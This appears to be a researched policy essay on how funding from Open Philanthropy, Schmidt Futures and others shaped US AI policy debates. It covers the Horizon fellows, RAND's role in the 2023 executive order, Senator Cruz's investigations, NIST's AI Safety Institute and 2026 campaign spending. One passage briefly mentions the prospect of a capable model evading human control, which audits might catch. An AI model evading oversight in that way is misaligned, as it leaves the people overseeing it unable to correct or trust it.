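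Schmidt's critics thought he wanted too little regulation. In *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Winters (2022) objected that federal policy put AI development ahead of people's rights. Schmidt had invested in several AI companies while he chaired a national commission on AI. The commission urged the government to spend far more on AI research but, according to Winters, made no specific recommendations to Congress for protecting individuals. A private project that Schmidt later funded dismissed protective regulation as "virtue signaling".

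Critics of Open Philanthropy used much the same reasoning to explain a push for more regulation. Because that reasoning can so easily discredit either position, it does little to help decide which one is right.

*Working the Refs*, a report by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, also used similar language, describing an "influence apparatus" that created an "illusion of consensus". It counted at least 24 fellows in federal posts and called them Schmidt's allies, but documented close ties to him for only about five.

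Later accounts also stated the claim more strongly. Schmidt Futures was one of more than twenty backers of the programme, according to a letter from Grassley (2023), a Republican senator from Iowa, to the White House science office. The Washington Times (2022) said that Schmidt's firm covered the fellows' salaries and did not mention the other backers in that sentence. It also said that more than two dozen of the jobs were in the White House, whereas Grassley counts officials across the whole administration.

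In reply, Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) made a case similar to that of Horizon's defenders. It said that the company was one of 20 contributors and had no control over appointments, and that the government had used pooled philanthropic money to fill posts for more than 25 years. As with Horizon, these points answer the charge that a donor gives orders better than they answer the charge that a donor helps decide who gets the job.

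The evidence against Schmidt was stronger in one way, because some of it came from inside the government. According to an August 2021 White House email cited by Grassley, the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for one official, Marc Aidinoff, who later became acting chief of staff at the science office. The office's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a Schmidt-funded fellowship, according to Winters, and its former general counsel filed a whistleblower complaint. No similar evidence has come out about the Open Philanthropy-funded fellows in Congress, but congressional offices are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so any such documents would be harder to obtain.

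### What a funder's identity does show

Knowing who funds a group of experts can help a listener judge how much weight to give their agreement. Suppose five experts tell a senator that they favour reporting requirements. If they reached that view separately, their agreement is good evidence that the requirements are wise. But if one donor chose all five because they already held that view, the senator would have heard the same advice whether or not the requirements were wise. All five may be honest and well informed, but their agreement is then little better evidence than the opinion of one of them.

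This matters more than usual in AI safety because the field's funders helped create its expertise. Taillandier and colleagues quote Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 that no academic or other field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. A grantmaker who believes that has good reason to pay for new institutes and train new specialists. But many of the experts Congress later consults will then owe their careers partly to that grantmaker.

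*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a paper by Ahmed and colleagues in the journal First Monday, describes how the AI safety field sustains itself. They call the field an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, which in their account reinforce one another. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same circle, go to work for an AI company and then read safety research on the community's forums. Members bring the community's ideas to the companies, universities and policy organizations they join.

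Horizon's fellowship fits this pattern, and the paper explains how people can come to agree without anyone instructing them. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel groups in depth, including researchers who work on AI's present harms, so the paper cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than other small fields. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff also trace the field's growth partly to its closeness to major donors, and relay a criticism that it is a "near-monoculture".

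The critics have connections of their own. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the First Monday issue on AI and power, both belong to Data & Society, a research institute. Its director, Janet Haven, told the Senate in December 2023 to concentrate on present harms. Using these links to dismiss the criticism would be no fairer to Haven than the same treatment is to Alstott.

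A better remedy is to make experts' claims easier for outsiders to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to Ahmed and colleagues by proposing that researchers publish their materials and document their tests, so that their claims depend less on trust and reputation. Such rules would help most with technical claims and less with judgements about which dangers deserve attention first, but many of the October story's critics cared about those judgements.

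### Present harms and Congress's attention

Researchers who work on bias, privacy and surveillance complained that focusing on a hypothetical catastrophe could take attention away from people whom AI is already harming, because Congress has few staff who understand AI and limited time for hearings. This could be true even if nobody involved owned shares in AI companies and everyone at Open Philanthropy was sincere.

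Some of these researchers were as worried about the quality of the argument as about the lost time. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the House Science Committee that people read understanding into a machine's output because they supply the meaning themselves. They can then worry about "fantasy scenarios instead of real-world risks and harms". An essay in Scientific American lists some of those harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and wage theft through software that manages workers.

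Four days after Politico's first story, Human Rights Watch and 86 other groups asked Congress to focus on AI's current effects and consult the communities affected (Human Rights Watch's *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights* (2023)). In their letter, which the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project published, they asked that future Senate forums draw on those communities' expertise. Getting 87 organizations to sign a letter takes time, so the groups had probably begun before the story appeared.

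The fullest statement of the case came on 6 December 2023, at a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, argued that predictions of an AI catastrophe are impossible to prove or disprove, and said she saw no empirical evidence to justify making them Congress's main concern. She wrote that politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war, by contrast, knew what nuclear weapons did to people. Haven accepted that a doomsday scenario was a risk, and thought that laws against present harms would also help with later ones, because mandatory testing and reporting would reveal new dangers as they emerged.

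Brauner and Chan had started from the opposite concern but reached a similar conclusion. They blamed both kinds of harm on developers' inability to make systems behave as intended, and on competition that rewards hasty release. For example, one American health system used an algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm measured need by past spending, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. Nobody had intended that result, and Brauner and Chan feared that the same kind of failure in a much more capable system could be catastrophic. They recommended independent audits, which had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a model evading human control.

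Others also rejected the choice between present harms and uncertain future hazards. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, cited a working group's view that both "warrant urgent attention" (VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*). A contributor to The Hill wrote that the quarrel had given Congress a "false choice" and led to inaction.

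The overlap is limited. The order's reporting requirement would not help people whom an algorithm wrongly refused housing benefit, because training such an algorithm would take far fewer than the 10^26 operations that trigger the requirement. A law against discrimination would not stop a thief from copying a model's weights. Staff time is also limited, so work on one of these problems leaves less time for the other.

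In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, showing participants different accounts of AI's risks and then measuring their concern. According to the University of Zurich, people remained alert to present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. This is good evidence that such warnings don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about Congress, where a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, however many problems its members worry about.

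The Senate's schedule offers a partial check. Haven spoke at one of nine forums that Schumer and his partners held in 2023, and others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright. Three of the four senators she addressed had hosted Open Philanthropy-funded fellows, and they still heard her case. Campos and Schiff add that government documents on AI very commonly devote large sections to its ethical implications. But discussing a risk at a forum does not mean that a bill will address it. Nobody appears to have done a proper test, which would compare how much staff time and how many pages of draft legislation went to each kind of risk in offices with and without fellows.

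### How effective altruists reacted

A small group of effective altruists disagreed online about the October story. Several thought Politico had been unfair. One complained that it held critics of effective altruism to a lower standard of evidence than its defenders. Another said that a few minutes of searching would have shown how much the movement had written on whether catastrophe was likely. One commenter was also frustrated that the story presented Levine's argument that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies most, then followed it with a rebuttal that gave no reasons.

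One participant accepted much of the conflict-of-interest charge. He thought it very reasonable to raise the funder's investments, board seats and marriages, and did not think people who trusted Open Philanthropy less than he did were acting in bad faith. But he guessed, with about 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would look no riskier than companies' and foundations' usual efforts to influence Congress, and he asked for evidence either way.

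Another participant told the others to stop blaming journalists. This person wrote that Open Philanthropy's money and its influence in Congress were facts, and that much of the movement's writing on AI was written as if readers already shared its beliefs. The same person asked why the movement demanded careful measurement from malaria charities but accepted so little of it for work on AI safety. Someone else suggested that people working on catastrophic risks should cooperate more visibly with those working on present harms.

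One participant in the discussion also passed on a complaint that none of the four retellings had made. A campaigner had claimed that the movement's institutions would not pay for public campaigns to pause AI development because they feared losing their influence with AI companies. If that is right, the funder's ties to those companies may have made its policy work more cautious, and people who wanted stricter rules had the most reason to object.

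## How Congress and political campaigns used the stories

On 14 December 2023, the day before Politico published its story about RAND, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST had just set up a US AI Safety Institute to carry out parts of the executive order, and the members asked how the institute would choose which outside researchers to fund for work on AI safety. Within two weeks, the press was describing the letter as a warning about RAND.

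### The House letter to NIST

The signers, who included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, were mainly concerned about the quality of the research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) quotes them as writing that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from outside experts' criticism. They warned that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop. They asked NIST to brief them on its plans, award money transparently and hold recipients to the usual standards of federal research.

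Neither that summary nor Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) mentions RAND. According to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023), the letter doesn't name RAND either, but it links to a RAND report. The link illustrates a complaint about organizations that make speculative claims about AI's benefits or risks without evidence, hide behind secrecy or cite work that has not been peer-reviewed. The signers therefore used RAND's work as an example of weak research and did not identify RAND as an organization that NIST planned to fund.

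The RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* gave early results from a study of whether language models could help someone plan such an attack, and concluded that they could. In January 2024 RAND published the full results, which showed no statistically significant difference between plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone. The signers had good reason to be wary of the early findings, though RAND deserves some credit for publishing a result that weakened its warning.

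Other accounts connected the letter to RAND more directly. In February 2024 VentureBeat wrote that the lawmakers were "particularly concerned" about a planned research partnership between NIST and RAND, which it described a month later as a potential grant. If the letter does not name RAND, VentureBeat can't have taken this concern from it, though the lawmakers may have expressed it to reporters. DailyAI reported that the institute had engaged two groups but did not establish that RAND was one of them. It also cited Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND in predicting tighter regulation. But NIST develops tests and voluntary standards and cannot regulate AI companies, so a research grant from it could affect regulation only indirectly.

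Politico's October story might have influenced the signers, but its December story came out too late. The October story listed the House Science Committee among the hosts of Open Philanthropy-funded fellows. Having a fellow on staff evidently did not stop the committee's leaders from criticizing AI safety research.

### The institute's budget

NIST does not appear to have published a reply to the letter, and no grant from the institute to RAND is publicly known. The institute had little money for grants. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat in February 2024 that the institute was an "unfunded mandate" because the executive order behind it provided no money. She knew of no plans for research grants.

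Support for the institute extended to lawmakers who doubted the research it might fund. In January 2024 Senators Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Maria Cantwell asked for $10 million to set it up, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Young, Heinrich and Rounds had each hosted an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow, so a critic could see the request as the fellows' work. But on 22 February Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, who had both signed the sceptical House letter, led a House request for the same amount, and Lofgren joined them, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024).

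In March, Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million for the institute, about 0.6 percent of the agency's annual budget. The money had to cover the institute's own staff and testing, so it would have left little for outside researchers.

The greatest threat to the institute came a year later and was unrelated to RAND. The Trump administration planned to dismiss federal employees still on probation, typically their first year in a post. Fortune (2025) warned that this might end the institute, because most of its staff were that new. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, was still asking House appropriators to fund NIST fully.

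### Cruz's letters to four agencies

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation into the fellowships on 1 July 2024. He wrote to the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission. In his letter to the Department of Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he wrote that critics had "reasonable concerns" about fellows serving their funders. His only source for this was Politico's October story. He cited a March 2024 New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce.

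The October story was largely about Congress, but Cruz asked only about agencies. He had a legal reason for this, since the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers agencies and his committee oversees the Commerce Department. It also meant he did not have to ask about Republican senators who had hosted fellows, or about his own committee, which the story had named as a host.

In April 2024 the White House said agencies had completed every task the executive order had set for its first 180 days, although they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. In his letter, Cruz asked who had done the work and gave four possible answers: agencies could have hired more staff, paused other projects, given existing employees extra duties or brought in fellows.

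The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, replaces the letter's first three options with an ellipsis, so the sentence says agencies "would have had to . . . bring on AI fellows". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) printed the shortened sentence too. The full letter raises a fair question about staffing, but the shortened version presents fellows as the only possible answer.

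Cruz had better grounds for complaining that nobody knew how many such people there were. Agencies did not have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office. As Axios notes, the Government Accountability Office had found in 2022 that the personnel office lacked complete and accurate data and did not know how often agencies used the Act. Commerce was also asking Congress for 39 new AI-related positions without disclosing how many people it already had on that work, a figure that a senator of either party could reasonably have wanted first.

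He asked Commerce to list everyone working there under the Act or similar programmes, with their title, office and duties, and to supply each person's written agreement. He did not ask who funded the organizations that had sent them. An agreement might show how the agency and the employer split the salary, but it did not have to name the employer's donors, so Commerce could have answered every question in full without revealing whether Open Philanthropy had paid for anyone.

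The four agencies had until 15 July to respond. Commerce had not answered earlier inquiries from the committee's staff, and when Cruz wrote to RAND two months later, he did not cite a reply from any of the agencies. As a member of the minority party, he could request documents but could not issue a subpoena on his own.

### Cruz's letter to RAND

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. He repeatedly called Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, the "AI Czar" and claimed that the leaders of the organizations and companies he described were funding her campaign. He also accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media posts, citing its research and contracts on misinformation.

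The Senate Commerce Committee's published copy of Cruz's letter has 32 footnotes, but the letter's account of RAND's part in the order comes largely from Politico's December story. Cruz draws on that story for Matheny's remark to his staff, the spokesperson's description of RAND's work and the "substantial" drafts. He mainly adds a comparison between Alstott's testimony and the order, and several claims about RAND's ties.

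| Cruz's claim | Source he cites | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 | Politico and Open Philanthropy's grant pages | Correct for the April and October gifts |
| The order contains all six of Alstott's recommendations | The testimony and the order | Wrong; section 4 contains none in full |
| Open Philanthropy is the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI | A Politico story of February 2024 | Wrong; its money came mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune |
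| Matheny is a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's announcement of September 2023 | Out of date; he left in December 2023 |
| Matheny sits on Horizon's board | Horizon's website | Misleading; he served on its advisory board |

An advisory board normally gives an organization advice and contacts, while a board of directors controls its budget and can dismiss its head. Matheny's seat on Horizon's advisory board did tie RAND to Horizon, but Cruz's wording suggests that Matheny helped govern Horizon. Cruz also described Horizon as placing staff in federal agencies and think tanks, again leaving out Congress.

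The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists five requests. Besides asking about RAND's role in the order, the staff involved and any outside pay they received, Cruz wanted:

- the names of people RAND had hired from the federal government since Biden signed the order
- every federal grant or contract since January 2021 related to misinformation or AI
- all meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023
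- all documents and research that RAND had given the federal government since 20 January 2021

RAND had two weeks to answer and could hardly have met the last request in that time, because it covered nearly four years of work, most of it unrelated to AI. The list of meetings would have been more useful, because it could have shown which officials RAND's staff met while the White House was preparing the order. Cruz could have learned more by asking only for the drafts of section 4 and the emails sent with them, and RAND would have found it harder to dismiss that request as a search for anything embarrassing.

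RAND does not appear to have published a reply. After Biden left office, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News Digital that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers". That differs in emphasis from the earlier description of RAND's work as initial recommendations. If officials approached RAND first, its work looks more like technical help than an attempt to set the agenda. But the spokesperson did not say whether officials had asked a narrow question, such as one about computing thresholds, or had asked what the order should contain, and did not mention drafts.

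### From donors to foreign influence

By December 2024 Cruz had asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether foreign groups had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign interests to register and disclose it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) singles out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that had lobbied federal lawmakers and officials and co-hosted a conference on AI policy in San Francisco. *Frontier AI Regulation*'s lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked there.

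Open Philanthropy has funded the Centre, which makes the charge of foreign influence harder to interpret. If an American foundation pays a British think tank to study AI policy and the think tank then lobbies Congress, foreign staff are doing the lobbying with much of their funding coming from the United States. The law mainly requires disclosure, so it would not necessarily have stopped the Centre's work. Garland left office a few weeks later, and there is no public sign that the Justice Department took up the request.

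Axios had predicted in July that a Republican Senate could bring a lengthy investigation. Republicans won the Senate in November 2024 and Cruz became the committee's chairman, which gave him much more power to obtain documents. He does not appear to have used it to get RAND's drafts. In April 2025 he opened an inquiry into another nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, over possible misuse of federal grants. His earlier complaint about Horizon was instead that private money paid for government staff.

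Cruz also mentions, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, that the Forum had joined the AI Safety Institute's consortium, a group of outside organizations that gave NIST technical advice. That is weak evidence of special influence because, according to VentureBeat, anyone could join the consortium for $1,000 a year.

In June 2026, House Republicans Brett Guthrie, John Joyce and Bob Latta asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns to slow American AI and block the infrastructure it needs, The Washington Times (2026) reported. They relied on investigations by two advocacy groups, the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future. Their accusation was broader than the earlier attacks and did not concern fellowships or RAND, but it also explained support for slower AI development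 by who was paying for it.

### The money in the 2026 campaign

The argument about domestic donors continued in the press, notably in the Washington Examiner's articles on Horizon and Buchanan. The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, produced a report on spending linked to Moskovitz, and critics disputed its figures.

Any total for AI policy spending depends heavily on what is counted. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and Horizon, for example, also supported work on other technologies. Counting every dollar gives a much larger figure than counting only the work on AI. Neither figure would measure how much of the money went to people who favoured stricter rules.

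Other donors were spending directly on elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports candidates who prefer light national rules to separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

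Public First, led by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic pledged it $20 million in February 2026. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that asked Congress to fund NIST. He has openly supported safeguards in each role, though someone mapping a pro-regulation network could start with him.

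Leading the Future's initial commitments were roughly equal to everything Open Philanthropy gave CSET between 2019 and 2021, and more than six times Open Philanthropy's two 2023 gifts to RAND combined. The comparison is imperfect because a private foundation such as Good Ventures may not pay for election campaigns. Its grants could place a fellow in a senator's office but could not fund an advertisement against the senator. Leading the Future can threaten members of Congress with defeat, a kind of influence that no fellow has.

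The conflict-of-interest argument against Moskovitz also applies to these donors. Andreessen and Horowitz could profit from light regulation of the companies they invest in, and Brockman has an interest in OpenAI's success. Anthropic's pledge is stronger evidence of what the company wants than its ties to Open Philanthropy were, because the company is spending its own money. Anthropic wants more regulation than Leading the Future does, and it may believe that regulation would hurt its competitors more. The pledge doesn't show whether Anthropic supports safeguards for that reason or because it thinks AI is dangerous.

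The 2026 spending also undermines one of Cruz's assumptions. His letter to RAND treated OpenAI and Anthropic as established companies that would both gain from Biden's order, with Open Philanthropy as their joint charity. Less than two years later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic were funding opposing sides of a dispute over AI regulation. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation does not prove OpenAI's position, but the two companies' leaders did not share a political plan.

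### Rules, grants and placements after 2023

The stories do not seem to have changed the rules on fellowships. There is no sign that either chamber stopped donors from paying fellows or that Congress amended the Intergovernmental Personnel Act in response. Republican offices kept taking fellows from Horizon.

The House letter had asked for transparency and better science in research grants. Foushee, one of its signers, later tried to give NIST a clearer power to fund outside work. Her *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* proposed letting NIST support universities and nonprofit research organizations doing independent research on measuring AI's risks. RAND, whose report the letter had cited, is a nonprofit research organization and would fit that description.

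Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND. The gifts listed since the stories total $21 million, compared with $16 million for the two 2023 gifts that drew the criticism. Horizon also kept recruiting fellows. No donor or congressional office has said that the publicity made it more cautious.

Suspicion of effective altruism did lead to a dispute over one government appointment. In March 2024 NIST was about to hire Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, for a senior post at the AI Safety Institute. According to at least two anonymous sources quoted by VentureBeat, staff members threatened to resign because they feared that his ties to the movement would compromise the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for work the executive order had assigned to the institute,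 such as assessing whether AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. He also thought it would be a shame if NIST lost its best scientists over the appointment.

Christiano got the job. In his July letter to Commerce, Cruz mistakenly called Christiano the head of the institute, whose director was Elizabeth Kelly. Cruz objected to Christiano's past work at OpenAI, while the NIST staff had reportedly objected to his links with effective altruism.

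President Trump's revocation of the executive order was a much bigger change, but he had promised it at a rally in Iowa on 2 December 2023, two weeks before Politico's story on RAND appeared. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise and said that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. It did not mention RAND or Open Philanthropy.

The clearest changes were in personal ties to Anthropic. After the October story, Matheny and Muehlhauser gave up their positions there, and Moskovitz gave up personal ownership of his shares. The publicity may have sped up these decisions, but none of the three has publicly said so.
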